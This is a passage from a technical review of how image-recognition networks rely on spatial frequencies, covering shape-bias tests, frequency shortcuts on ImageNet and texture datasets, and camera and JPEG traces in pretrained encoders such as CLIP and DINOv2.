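Here *Ē*(*ω*) is the share of the heatmap's power at frequency *ω*. If half the power is at 10 cycles and half at 50, Λ is 30. More accurate networks had a lower Λ, and transformers had a slightly lower Λ than convolutional networks of the same accuracy.

But a heatmap's frequency can differ from that of the detail a network uses. If a network recognised a dog by the fine detail of its fur, and every hair mattered equally, a heatmap that recorded only each pixel's importance would be a smooth, dog-shaped bright area with mostly low frequencies. The study by Garity and colleagues therefore shows that accurate networks draw on broader regions of the image, but not that they ignore fine detail within those regions.

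Another test combined the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another. Networks that more often classified the combined image as the photograph that supplied the phases tended to have a higher shape bias. This is weak evidence about which frequencies the networks rely on, because low and high frequencies both have phases.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

If shape bias predicts frequency use poorly, the cue-conflict test may be part of the reason. Burgert and colleagues object that it measures which cue is more noticeable in an artificial image, while a network may depend on a different cue in ordinary photographs. The "texture" in these images also includes colour and parts of outlines. In one image, the shape of a boat is filled with chair texture that contains recognisable pieces of chair, so a network that chooses "chair" may be recognising small shapes. Burgert and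 colleagues also repeat the earlier criticisms that texture covers the background and that people answered by clicking on icons, which favoured shape.

Fenil Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of the background on a larger scale in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). When they removed the conflicting texture from the background, scores rose across 86 networks. The rise was about as large as the one from training on stylized images, although the networks themselves hadn't changed.

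To deal with the problem that a network can score well by being bad at texture, they use a corrected score:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{N}}$$

The first part is the square root of the usual shape bias, and *N* is the total number of images. A network that assigns 80% of images to the shape class and 20% to the texture class scores 0.80. One that assigns 8% to shape and 2% to texture has the same usual shape bias but scores only 0.25. This correction gives higher scores to networks that recognise the shapes, but it doesn't separate coarse shapes from sharp outlines, so the score is no closer to measuring frequency.

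### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with the suppression test described earlier. They smoothed an image's texture or shuffled small pieces of the image to break up local shapes. They also tested images without colour. Besides ResNet-50, they tested other networks and 20 people, who chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of accuracy each observer kept.

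| Observer | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| EfficientNet | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP ViT | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shapes in the images were broken up, and it brought the network close to an ordinary ViT with over three times as many parameters. Here too, training explains much of the apparent difference between architectures, but not all of it, since EfficientNet kept only 24%. The CLIP network came closest to people, but captions may not be the cause, because it also learned from far more images than most of the others.

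Shuffling, like the blacked-out squares in the 2021 tests, adds artificial edges to the image, and these probably explain part of ResNet-50's drop. The pieces were about 37 pixels wide, and Doshi and colleagues mention a network that uses only patches of up to 33 pixels and still classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Pieces of this size can therefore hold enough information to classify many photographs.

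Shuffling leaves the fine detail inside each piece intact, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy. The model may still benefit from high frequencies, but the detail within the pieces was not enough to maintain its accuracy.

The same architecture can learn to rely on quite different cues depending on its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on satellite and medical images. Smoothing reduced accuracy more for the satellite networks than for networks trained on everyday photographs, which makes sense because a field or a residential area may have no characteristic outline. The medical networks tended to depend more on colour.

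### The arrangement of parts

An object's overall shape depends on how its parts fit together, and neither cue conflict nor smoothing tests this directly. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it recognises both. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

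ResNet-50 succeeded on 17% of the pairs and a ViT-B/16 trained with labels on 24%. DINOv2's ViT-B/14 reached 61%, and a SigLIP ViT-B/16 reached 78%, even though its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than that of the ViT trained with labels. Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias but hardly changed the success rate. Across all 86 networks, shape bias explained only about 41% of the variance in success rate.

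The large gap between the two ViT-B/16 networks suggests that pretraining matters a great deal, but architectural details can matter too. Label-trained versions of ViT-B/16 that encode the relative positions of patches scored between 39% and 53%, while the standard version, which encodes absolute positions, scored 24%.

A high score on these pairs shows that a network uses the arrangement of the pieces, but the network may still need fine detail to recognise an ear or a trunk before it can work out how the parts fit together.

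Doshi and colleagues also applied the masking test to their own collection of networks, which includes CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, none of which Subramanian and colleagues tested. The masking result had a correlation of 0.83 with the score on the picture pairs, compared with 0.55 for shape bias. They call the correlation positive and the masking measure bandwidth, which taken literally would mean that the networks with the highest scores have the widest channels. The human result would lead one to expect the opposite. They may have reversed the scale so that a higher value means a narrower channel, but they don't say so, and they list no widths for individual networks. Their result therefore can't settle whether large-scale pretraining brings the channel closer to the human width.

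### Inferring frequency use from shape bias

Eight of the 48 ResNet-50s had a shape bias above 50%. All of these except the one trained on stylized images kept between 75% and 84% of their accuracy on low-pass images, compared with 63% for the original network. It is therefore reasonable to guess that a ResNet-50 will lose less accuracy when high frequencies are missing if a new training method gives it a much higher shape bias.

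The same guess doesn't work for the ability to use high frequencies. Five of the eight networks, all adversarially trained, had lost almost all of it. One was about the same as the original, and the other two could recognise several times as many high-pass images as the original. The network with the highest high-frequency score of all 48, 13%, also had a higher shape bias than the original (32% compared with 21%). Whether a network loses its ability to use fine detail seems to depend on how its shape bias rose.

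The inference is weaker still for a network with a different architecture and much more training data, such as ViT-22B. Its shape bias of 87% is some reason to expect it to cope well with blurred photographs. Researchers would have to filter or mask its input directly to find out whether it also depends less on fine detail than a smaller network.

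## 2023 to 2026: frequency shortcuts at ImageNet scale and in low frequencies

Low-pass and high-pass filters remove whole bands, so tests that use them can miss a network's dependence on a few scattered frequencies for a single category. Since 2022, researchers at the University of Twente have been searching for what they call frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise a category instead of the object's other features. They found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers, first on a ten-category dataset and then on ImageNet. The frequencies need not be high. In 2026, a mostly Harvard-based group reported that networks trained to recognise tissue, cloth and terrain often depend on the very lowest frequencies, and that removing those frequencies can make the networks more accurate.

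### How to find a frequency shortcut

The idea comes from *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper, but the results of its search depended heavily on the order in which it removed frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, used a ranking that avoids this problem. It starts with a trained network and the test images of one category, such as zebras:

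1. Remove one frequency from all the zebra images and record how much the network's loss rises. Restore it and do the same for every other frequency.
2. Rank the frequencies by the rise in loss and keep the top 5%.
3. Remove the other 95% from every test image, whether or not it shows a zebra, and let the network classify what is left.

Wang and colleagues count the remaining frequencies as a shortcut if the network still recognises most of the zebras but also labels many other things as zebras. They consider these false alarms because they suggest that the frequencies push the network towards "zebra" whatever the picture shows.

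They applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet categories. With complete images, a ResNet-18 recognised 96% of the zebras and misclassified 0.2% of the other images as zebras. With only the top 5% of zebra frequencies left, it recognised 80% of the zebras and classified 12% of the other images as zebras. For container ships, it recognised 54% in the filtered images and misclassified 19% of the other images as container ships.

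The first of these numbers is better evidence than the second. A network that recognises 80% of zebras from a twentieth of the frequencies can use those frequencies. But a false alarm on a filtered image doesn't show that the network ignores the other frequencies in a complete image, because the filter has removed information that might have corrected the error. False alarms can also come from a default answer. In one extreme case, with only 1% of frequencies left, a ResNet-18 recognised 94% of the ships but also called 64% of the other images ships. It may answer "ship" whenever it detects faint stripes.

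The ranking can also miss shortcuts. If two frequencies carry the same cue, removing only one barely changes the loss, so both can rank low.

### Why some categories attract shortcuts

Wang and colleagues suspected that networks learn whichever frequencies separate the categories most easily. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, a network learned low frequencies first, but perhaps only because they were the most useful in that dataset.

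To test this, they built artificial 32-pixel images in four classes by adding waves together. One class contained waves from only one of four frequency bands, and they varied the band. ResNet-18 learned this class first every time, even when it contained only the highest band. This doesn't quite prove that the network learned high frequencies first, because every other class in that version contained low frequencies, so the network could have recognised this class by their absence.

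For photographs, they compared the average strength *E* of each frequency in one category with its strength in every other category:

$$\text{score}_i(u,v) = \sum_{j \ne i} \operatorname{sign}\big(E_i(u,v) - E_j(u,v)\big)$$

With ten categories, the score is 9 if category *i* is the strongest at that frequency and −9 if it is the weakest. Zebra images were unusually strong at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird images were weak at nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on filtered images early in training. Its "zebra" answers were generally correct more often than its other answers, and it recognized a larger share of the hummingbirds than of other categories.

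Wang and colleagues describe the zebra shortcut as based on texture and the Siamese cat shortcut as based on shape. Images of Siamese cats had more low-frequency power than those of other categories, and the networks tended to use low frequencies to recognise them.

### Larger networks and augmentation

The table shows how six networks classified images that kept only the top 5% of frequencies for each category. The first number is the percentage of the category's images the network recognised, and the second is the percentage of other images it wrongly put in that category. AugMix blends several altered copies of each training image.

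| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 |
| ResNet-18 with stylized images | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 / 5 | 70 / 23 | 42 / 4 |
| VGG-16 | 6 / 5 | 70 / 42 | 66 / 4 |

AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for ships. Training on stylized images removed both but created a strong one for cats, probably because textures were no longer reliable and the coarse shape of a cat became an easier cue. ResNet-50 lost the zebra shortcut but gained one for airliners, recognising 54% of them with 22% false alarms.

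AutoAugment did best, although part of its success depends on the 5% cutoff. The AutoAugment network recognised 26% of the zebras with 5% of the frequencies left, but 64% with 10% left. Training with AutoAugment made the network rely on more frequencies, but still only a small share of them.

The comparison provides little evidence about whether scale would remove shortcuts. ResNet-50 was less accurate than ResNet-18 on complete images (86% versus 92%), which suggests that the ten categories contained too little data for the larger network to benefit from its size.

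Wang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B on ImageNet-10 and tested it on images filtered to keep only the frequencies they had found for the ResNet-18 trained on stylized images. It recognised 82% of the cats and 92% of the ships, with false alarm rates of 22% and 25%. They conclude that shortcuts transfer between architectures. That is reasonable for cats but can't be right for ships, because the ResNet-18 itself recognised only 6% of ships from those frequencies. The ViT evidently uses them in a way that the ResNet-18 did not.

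### Shortcuts on unfamiliar images

A shortcut should fail when an image lacks the cue and help when the cue is present. To test this, Wang and colleagues collected 700 paintings, sketches, sculptures, toys and similar images in ten categories related to the original ones. Horses replaced zebras, tabby cats replaced Siamese cats, and fishing vessels replaced container ships. An answer counted as correct if the network chose the related original category, such as zebra for a horse.

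No network labelled more than 6% of the horses as zebras, which was the answer counted as correct. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the zebra shortcut, but the ResNet-18 trained on stylized images had no zebra shortcut by the 5% test, and it labelled none of the horses as zebras. Counting this as a failure is also odd, since the lack of stripes is a good reason not to call a horse a zebra.

The results for ships are also mixed. Five of the six networks did better on fishing vessels than on the average category, which Wang and colleagues interpret as an illusion of generalisation created by the ship shortcut. But the network trained on stylized images had the largest advantage, with 64% on fishing vessels compared with an average of 49%, and it had no ship shortcut. The experiment on ten categories therefore shows that networks can classify from few frequencies, but it gives weak evidence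 about how much this harms their generalisation.

### The search on ImageNet

Ranking frequencies one at a time is too slow for ImageNet. A 224-pixel image has about 25,000 distinct frequencies, since the 50,176 Fourier components come in mirrored pairs. Testing each one on the 50,000 validation images would take 1.25 billion classifications for a single network.

In *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for frequency shortcuts with a hierarchical method that needs less computation. They tested groups of frequencies first, then searched within the groups that mattered. They applied the method to ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B and CCT, a compact transformer that starts with convolutional layers. Both the convolutional networks and the transformers had learned frequency shortcuts, so going from ten categories to 1,000, with far more photographs,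 did not remove them.

Most of these shortcuts matched textures. They helped networks on test sets that differ from ImageNet but keep the textures of real objects, and hurt them on drawings and other renditions. A leopard photographed in an unusual place still has spots at the usual scale relative to its body, but an outline drawing may have none. Shortcuts can therefore raise a network's score on a benchmark made of photographs, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks test for them explicitly.

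This only appears to conflict with Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of 48 ResNet-50s, in which networks that could recognise some high-pass images also did better on artistic versions of objects. The two studies measured different things. A network can use fine detail well in general without depending on a narrow set of frequencies for any one category, and such a set can include low frequencies.

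The ImageNet result also leaves open what happens with much larger datasets, because all four networks learned only from ImageNet. Wang and colleagues had argued earlier that shortcuts come from regularities in the data, and hundreds of millions of captioned images might contain fewer such regularities, or different ones.

### Tissue, cloth and terrain

The most direct way to find out how much a frequency shortcut harms a network is to remove those frequencies before training and see whether the network does better. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, using images that have no single object in the middle. Their datasets included 77,000 microscope images of bowel tissue in 14 classes, 350,000 photographs of clothing in 27 fabrics, and 30,000 photographs of ground surfaces, such as grass and leaves, in 40 classes. A fourth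 dataset mixed real photographs with AI-generated ones, and CIFAR-10 served as a comparison.

Instead of the Fourier transform, they used the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It builds each colour channel of a 224-pixel image from patterns of the form

$$\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{448}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{448}$$

where *x*, *y*, *u* and *v* each run from 0 to 223. A pattern completes *u*/2 cycles across the image and *v*/2 cycles down it. If one arranges the patterns in a square, with *u* increasing to the right and *v* increasing downwards, the finest are in the bottom right corner. Şirin and colleagues removed them one diagonal at a time, where *u* + *v* is the same for all patterns on a diagonal, and they call each diagonal a frequency component.

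The first component contains one pattern, *u* = *v* = 0, which is the average level of each colour channel. The second contains two half-cycle patterns, which represent differences in brightness between opposite sides of the image. Şirin and colleagues removed the first 17 components from the clothing images, which eliminates all detail up to 8 cycles per image along a row. These components contain only 153 of the 50,176 patterns in each channel, but they hold a large share of the image's power.

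For each amount of removal, they filtered both the training and the test images and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch. Removing middle or high frequencies made little difference to accuracy, but removing low frequencies raised it on all four texture datasets, by up to 10%. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.6%, not much more than the variation between training runs. In a separate experiment with AI-generated images, a network trained on Midjourney images and tested on Glide images gained up to 25%.

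### Average colour

Removing the first component alone can produce much of the improvement. The table shows how results on ordinary test data, averaged over six training settings, changed as Şirin and colleagues removed more of the lowest components.

| Components removed | ResNet-50 on terrain (%) | ViT-S on tissue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 82.1 |
| 2 | 75.4 | 82.1 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 82.1 |
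| 8 | 75.9 | 82.2 |

Removing the first component subtracts each image's average colour, which accounted for 7 of the nearly 8 points the terrain networks gained. The effect is reliable: a ResNet-50 improved by 5 to 8 points under all 12 training settings. But the finding is narrower than "low-frequency shortcut" suggests, because these networks had apparently learned to associate classes with overall brightness or colour, which can change with the weather, the lighting or the camera. Randomly recolouring the training images might have helped in much the same way.

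Low frequencies in both colour and brightness seem to matter. Şirin and colleagues separated the images into one greyscale and two colour channels. Removing low frequencies from only the greyscale channel or only the colour channels helped less than removing them from all three.

It may seem strange that a network can do better with less information. One explanation is that an easy cue stops the network from learning harder ones. With two categories and the usual loss, each training image changes the weight of a feature in proportion to

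$$(1-p)\,x$$

where *x* is the strength of the feature and *p* is the probability the network already gives to the right answer. If average colour alone brings *p* to 0.99, the pull on every other feature is 50 times weaker than at *p* = 0.5. The network then has little reason to learn the weave of a fabric, even if the weave would be a better guide to new images. Theoretical work from 2020 and 2021, which Şirin and colleagues cite, describes versions of this effect.

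They conclude that higher frequencies predict the class better than the lowest ones. For the clothing images, though, "higher" means anything above about 8 cycles per image, which includes much that people see easily. Removing the highest frequencies hardly changed accuracy, so the gain is not evidence that the best cues were in very fine detail.

### Which components a trained network depends on

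Şirin and colleagues also took networks trained on complete images and removed one component at a time from the test images only. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the component's contribution. For the terrain ResNet-50, the first component contributed 28%, and contributions fell steeply after that. When they trained the network without the lowest components, the contributions of the remaining components were more even and extended to higher frequencies.

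This test exaggerates the importance of low frequencies. A network trained on complete photographs may fail on one with its average colour subtracted because it was not trained on such images. Diagonals also divide the spectrum unevenly. Along a row, the octave from 1 to 2 cycles covers two diagonals, while the octave from 56 to 112 cycles covers 112. Since octaves hold similar power, deleting one diagonal removes about half of the first octave but less than 1% of the last. A network could therefore depend heavily on fine detail even if no single high-frequency component appears important.

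CIFAR-10 images also have most of their power at low frequencies, but the ResNet-50 trained on them had a much more even spread of contributions across frequencies. The steep fall-off for tissue, cloth and terrain therefore can't come entirely from the method. The gains after retraining are even stronger evidence, because retraining had exposed the network to filtered images.

The same pattern appeared in MobileNet-V3 and in two small ViTs. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of four networks and three texture datasets. Accuracy fell in the other two, which were the ViTs on the clothing images. Şirin and colleagues suggest that ViTs have a stronger bias towards low frequencies and that these photographs, which show models wearing the garments, have distracting backgrounds. Alternatively, the outline of the garment may have helped the ViTs recognise the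 fabric. If so, the low frequencies were a useful cue and therefore not a shortcut under the researchers' definition.

### Fog, blur and new backgrounds

The largest gains were on damaged images. Light fog lowered the accuracy of networks trained on complete texture images by up to 70%, and removing low frequencies recovered up to 40%.

These figures combine two effects. Şirin and colleagues added fog to the test images before removing the low frequencies, so their filter also removed much of the fog. Some of the gain would therefore appear even if the network had learned nothing new. In a second version of the test, they filtered the images both before and after adding fog, which doesn't separate the effects either.

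Blur is a better test of whether the networks changed, because the loss of high frequencies remains after the filter has removed the lowest ones. Some networks became more accurate on blurred images. Others became less accurate, probably because they had started to use detail that blur weakens. This resembles the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found in 2019.

Low frequencies also sometimes reduced accuracy on photographs of everyday objects. NICO++ contains 60 categories, such as rabbits and flowers, in six settings, including grass, rock, water and dim light. Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on four settings and tested it on one of the other two. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8% for one combination of settings and 4% for another, and accuracy also rose for seven more. The fog objection doesn't apply here, though filtering could still help by making dim and bright photographs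 more alike.

On photographs of galaxies and satellite images of land, by contrast, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by about 1% but raised it on damaged images by 3 to 7%. The networks depended heavily on low frequencies in both datasets, but Şirin and colleagues say these frequencies were not a shortcut, because removing them didn't improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

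### Image resolution

Shrinking the images made networks depend more on the first component. For terrain, its contribution rose from 28% at 224 pixels to 41% at 112 pixels and 47% at 56 pixels. For tissue, it rose from 24% to 33% and then 35% at the same sizes.

Şirin and colleagues explain that a smaller image concentrates information in lower bands. More exactly, halving the width and height discards the upper half of the frequencies in each direction. The average colour stays the same, but the network has less fine detail to use alongside it. This fits the earlier finding that networks fine-tuned on larger images had a lower shape bias.

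The block size used for the cosine transform also matters. JPEG uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. When Şirin and colleagues removed low frequencies from each block, larger blocks generally gave higher accuracy. They suggest that small blocks capture only part of a wide background cue. But removing low frequencies from small blocks also removes more of the image. Removing the average from every 8-pixel block deletes a 28 by 28 picture of the whole scene, which can contain up to 14 cycles along a row. This removes the coarse layout, which the network may need, along with the overall colour.

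### Frozen encoders

Şirin and colleagues tested whether large-scale pretraining removes the dependence on low frequencies. They used the terrain images to test DINOv2, its much larger successor DINOv3, and CLIP, training a linear classifier on the output of each frozen encoder. They also tested two encoders pretrained on tissue images: Hibou-L, which learned from images alone, and CONCH, which learned from images and text.

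By their definition, a network has a low-frequency shortcut if its contributions are concentrated at low frequencies and removing low frequencies from the training and test images raises accuracy on ordinary test data. The table reports both conditions for each encoder, with the terrain ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Network | Contribution of the lowest components | Accuracy when low frequencies are removed |
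|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, terrain | 28% for the first | Rises by about 8 points |
| DINOv2, terrain | 6% and 5% | Rises by up to 1.5% |
| DINOv3, terrain | 3% and 2.6% | Stable at first, then falls |
| CLIP, terrain | 14%, 8%, 15% and 11% | Falls sharply |
| Hibou-L, tissue | 6% to 9% | Stable at first, then falls |
| CONCH, tissue | Heavily concentrated | Falls sharply |

Of the pretrained encoders, only DINOv2 meets both conditions. Its gain was a few dozen images in the validation set, at the best of several amounts of removal. It gained more on damaged images, up to 4%. If DINOv2 has a shortcut, it is much weaker than ResNet-50's.

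CLIP depends far more on the lowest-frequency components, and Şirin and colleagues describe it as heavily biased towards them. But its accuracy fell when they removed these components, so the result shows dependence rather than a shortcut. The low frequencies may give CLIP real information about the terrain, as they seem to give ResNet-50 real information about galaxies and satellite images. The result for CONCH also shows dependence rather than a shortcut. Şirin and colleagues write in their abstract that pretrained encoders for specific domains can also suffer from low-frequency shortcuts, but neither tissue encoder shows one by their definition.

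CLIP's loss of accuracy may also come from the test itself. Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on the filtered images, so it could adapt to them. With CLIP, only the linear classifier could adapt. The encoder was frozen, and the filtered images were unlike any it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues had found that training on low-pass images prevents most of the accuracy loss that low-pass filtering causes, but CLIP's encoder got no such training. Testing CLIP for a shortcut in the same way as ResNet-50 would require training the encoder itself on filtered images.

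Unfamiliarity may affect CLIP more than the other encoders. DINOv2's pretraining recolours its images, so an image without its usual average colour is less unfamiliar to it. Şirin and colleagues likewise suggest that CLIP does worse because its training lacks complex augmentation, and because captions reward broad descriptions of a scene. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them from the effects of other differences between the encoders. The CLIP version they used has 32-pixel patches, while DINOv2 has 14-pixel patches and DINOv3 has 16-pixel ones. They also trained the linear classifiers differently, using random crops and flips for DINOv2 and no augmentation for CLIP.

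They attribute DINOv3's more even spread to its size, since it has 840 million parameters, about ten times DINOv2's 86 million. But DINOv3 was also pretrained differently, so size is only one possible explanation. A large encoder may also represent the same cue in several components, so removing any one of them does little harm even though the encoder relies on the group.

On tissue images, a small network trained without the shortcut came close to the large encoders. ResNet-50 reached 84% accuracy on complete images and 88% without the low frequencies, compared with 90% for Hibou-L and 82% for CONCH, which each have more than ten times as many parameters.

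These experiments show reliance moving between bands in one case. When Şirin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 without the lowest frequencies, it learned to use higher ones, but those were the only ones left after filtering. The results for pretrained encoders don't show a comparable shift. DINOv3 depends less than DINOv2 on any single low component, but that could mean it uses higher frequencies more, or that it spreads its reliance over many low ones. Removing whole octaves instead of single diagonals would help distinguish these explanations. To test whether the amount of pretraining data causes the change, researchers would also have to vary only the dataset, keeping the architecture and objective the same.

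## 2025 to 2026: camera and file traces in large pretrained encoders

The lens, sensor and camera software affect a photograph's noise, colour and sharpness, and saving it as a JPEG changes the pixels again. These metadata traces can help predict the subject if, for example, people tend to photograph birds with one kind of camera and kitchens with another. Two studies by largely the same researchers found that many large encoders pick up such traces. Encoders trained on captions, which tend to have a high shape bias, are usually the most sensitive. The second study found that this sensitivity grows as the link between traces and categories in the training data gets stronger, so a larger dataset doesn't necessarily reduce it.

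### Reading file settings from an encoder

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders. Of these, 24 were trained on captioned images (versions of CLIP and SigLIP), 11 on ImageNet labels, and 12 by self-supervision (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3). The researchers processed each ImageNet photograph with a randomly chosen setting, then trained a linear probe to predict that setting from the encoder's output.

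Ramos and colleagues began with JPEG compression, which rounds the strengths of an image's cosine patterns, usually rounding the finest patterns most coarsely. They used quality settings of 75, 85 and 95, and stored colour either at full resolution or at half the width and height, a reduction people rarely notice. This gives six combinations, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

For sharpening, they used the formula

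$$\text{sharpened} = \text{image} + (\alpha - 1)(\text{image} - \text{blurred image})$$

with *α* set to 1, 2 or 4. The second bracket contains the detail that blurring removes. With *α* = 1 nothing changes, and with *α* = 4 the finest waves become four times as strong. The other two tests were resizing, which halved the image's width and height, doubled them or left them alone, and interpolation, the method a program uses to calculate new pixels when it resizes an image.

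Caption-trained encoders could exceed 80% accuracy in identifying JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. A ConvNeXt trained on captions did best on all four tests, and ConvNeXts trained on labels also did well. Self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. All these traces remained detectable even after the encoder's preprocessing rescaled every photograph to a fixed size.

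The JPEG result is the best evidence that encoders pick up imperceptible features. People would struggle to tell JPEG quality 85 from 95, but they could often notice when the finest detail was four times as strong or the resolution was halved. Ramos and colleagues describe the changes as subtle or even imperceptible, but they report no test with human observers.

### Reading camera settings from the edge of a photograph

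Researchers can't change the camera after a photograph is taken, so Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their Exif records, in which cameras store their model and settings. The encoders received only the pixels, and the probes had to predict eight properties, including the manufacturer, exposure time, aperture (the size of the lens opening) and focal length. The training and test sets had no photographers in common.

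A probe could also predict the camera from the subject of the photograph. For example, a photograph of a distant bird was probably taken with a long lens. To limit such clues, the researchers covered the middle 95% of each image, which leaves a frame about 3 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image.

With only this frame visible, the probe identified the right manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% of the time for some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. No self-supervised encoder reached 30%, and some label-trained ones stayed below 20%. But the families differed less than they had on file processing, and self-supervised encoders did best on some camera settings.

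An earlier version of the study reported a wider gap. Ramos and colleagues had covered the middle 90% of each photograph, apparently before each encoder cropped it, which would have left about 3% of the width visible at either side. Many encoders scale an image's shorter side to 256 pixels and keep the central 224, which cuts off 6% at each edge, so they may have received entirely black pictures. The revised version gives all encoders the same crop and covers the middle afterwards, so its smaller gap is more trustworthy.

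The visible frame can still contain scene content that hints at the camera settings. For example, a dark edge suggests low light, for which cameras use longer exposures or higher sensitivity. The probes' success therefore doesn't prove that encoders detect a camera's physical signature, though scene content doesn't explain the results for manufacturers as easily.

### When traces change the answer

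To test whether the traces affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues used nearest-neighbour classification on ImageNet. They compared each test image's vector with those of labelled images and predicted its category by a vote among the 10 most similar. For each test image, they controlled which labelled images had the same processing.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose an encoder gives two photographs of dogs a similarity of 0.60, and a dog and a wolf a similarity of 0.55. Suppose it also adds 0.08 whenever two images have the same JPEG settings. For a test photograph of a dog, the similarities would be:

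| Labelled images with the same JPEG settings as the test image | Similarity to dogs | Similarity to wolves |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Only dogs | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Only wolves | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The encoder ranks dogs first in every case except the last. An ordinary robustness test compresses the test images differently from all the labelled ones, as in the second row, so it would not reveal the problem.

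The real encoders behaved much like this. Accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline when none of the labelled images shared the test image's processing, or when the researchers assigned settings at random. For some encoders, it changed significantly when only labelled images from the right category, or only those from the wrong categories, shared the processing. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had little effect. Caption-trained encoders were the most affected and self-supervised ones the least.

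In one example with a caption-trained ConvNeXt, 4 of the 10 images nearest to a test image belonged to the right category when every image had the same JPEG settings. This rose to 8 when only images in the right category shared the test image's settings, and fell to 2 when only images in the wrong categories did. Ramos and colleagues use this example to illustrate the effect in one of the most affected encoders, so it isn't a typical result.

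The test for camera traces used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, with one photograph taken on a smartphone and the other on an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner in a collection. In one version, the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the partner. In the second version, they came from the same type as the given photograph, so the partner was the only one from the other type.

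Every encoder did worse in the second version, and caption-trained encoders generally lost the most. One fell from nearly perfect to about 85%. Ramos and colleagues write that encoders consistently fail in this situation, but that is too strong, because even that encoder found most of the partners. Some of the older cameras also date from the 2000s, so people might notice differences in colour or sharpness between their pictures and those from a recent phone.

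### From extreme arrangements to ordinary use

The classification test is deliberately extreme. In its harmful version, every image from a wrong category was processed the same way as the test image, and no image from the right category was. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is artificial but expect similar cases in practice. Random settings had only a small effect, which suggests that traces do little harm when spread evenly across categories.

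An uneven spread also occurs naturally in medical images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten encoders for microscope images of tissue. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and the classifiers' mistakes about cancer type came specifically from images of other types from the same centre. This matches the harmful version of the test. The trace may be visible, though, because centres also stain tissue differently.

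*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that large pathology encoders still showed scanner bias, in which a model's output for the same tissue varies with the scanner. A contrastive loss during fine-tuning reduced the bias.

Compression can also affect comparisons between vision-language models. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) recompressed the images in two benchmarks at settings that people can hardly tell apart. The models' ranking changed a lot on a benchmark that uses markers drawn on the images, but only two of nine models swapped places on a more general benchmark. Small changes in score can reorder models that are close together, so these results don't mean that compression badly impaired any of the models.

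### Measuring the link between JPEG settings and categories

Why would an encoder learn to represent compression at all? Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, proposed that traces predict categories in the training data and that networks learn them as shortcuts. They measured how closely JPEG settings and categories are associated using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible one:

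$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(m-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

*n* is the number of images, and *m* is the smaller of the number of categories and the number of settings. The sum covers every combination of category and setting, and "expected" is the number of images each combination would have if category and setting were unrelated.

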